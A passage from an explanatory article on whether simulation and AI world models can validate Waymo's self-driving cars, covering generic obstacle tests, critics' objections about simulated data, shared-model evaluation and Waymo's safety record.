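The method could work for cars if the test shapes were smaller. The smallest cube was 50 centimetres high, taller than most of the debris and many of the animals that Waymo cars have hit. Testing 30 sizes from 10 centimetres to 3 metres, at 20 distances and in five positions across the lane, would take 3,000 runs. These could show where detection starts to fail without anyone having to anticipate specific objects, such as a surfboard or an armchair.

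However, a cube is easy to detect because it is solid and has flat faces, whereas a ladder is mostly gaps and a plastic bag barely reflects radar. The test also doesn't show whether the software can tell if an object will run or if the vehicle can safely drive over it. Developers could add thin, soft and moving shapes, but each addition lengthens the list and brings back part of the problem the cubes were meant to solve. Schäfer and Cichon suggest only that generic shapes might represent most obstacles.

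### Developers and critics

Developers argue that they have no practical alternative to simulation. Urtasun points out that human drivers have a fatal crash roughly once in 100 million miles, a distance that 1,000 trucks would take a year to drive. Waymo considers it impossible to find every rare case on the road, and argues that a closed loop lets it discover some of them first.

Missy Cummings objects to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. She told Axios that this was "the ultimate in hubris" and would lead to deaths. She said that only testing can show whether a world model is good enough, and that companies do too little of it. Philip Koopman also asks where the ground truth is when "you have AI talking to AI". He accepts that simulation is essential but says that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every hazard.

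Koopman's question applies to Waymo's design. In December 2025 Waymo wrote that the same foundation model powers its driving software, its simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving. If that model wrongly treats slow driving through deep water as safe, all three may share the error. Building the new world model on Genie 3 could help, since Genie was trained on different data, but Waymo has not shown that the simulator's errors are independent of the driving software's.

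Waymo answered the critics in Axios by pointing to its safety record. By June 2026 its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence that Waymo's whole development process works in ordinary traffic, but weak evidence about the simulator. The company also learns from millions of real miles a week, and few of the serious-injury crashes would have involved animals or debris. Waymo itself wrote that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when they drive alone.

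The two sides disagree less than Cummings's language suggests. Urtasun told Axios that companies should have to prove that their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on them. Zhang, Wald and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is good enough to judge a world model for safety-critical use. They want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions, and they recommend continuing to require rigorous field tests until better methods exist.

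Simulation is more reliable for finding faults than for ruling them out. When a simulated car hits a dog, engineers can examine each step and judge whether the same collision could happen on a street. But a car that avoids the dog in 3,000 simulated runs may still hit a real one if the simulated dogs were not realistic enough.

Waymo could test this with its own recordings. Its driverless cars have hit at least 18 animals and have probably avoided many more. The company could recreate each encounter up to the moment the animal appeared, then have the world model generate the rest many times, using the software the car was running. It could then compare the share of simulated runs that end in a collision with what happened on the road. Waymo does not appear to have published such a comparison.
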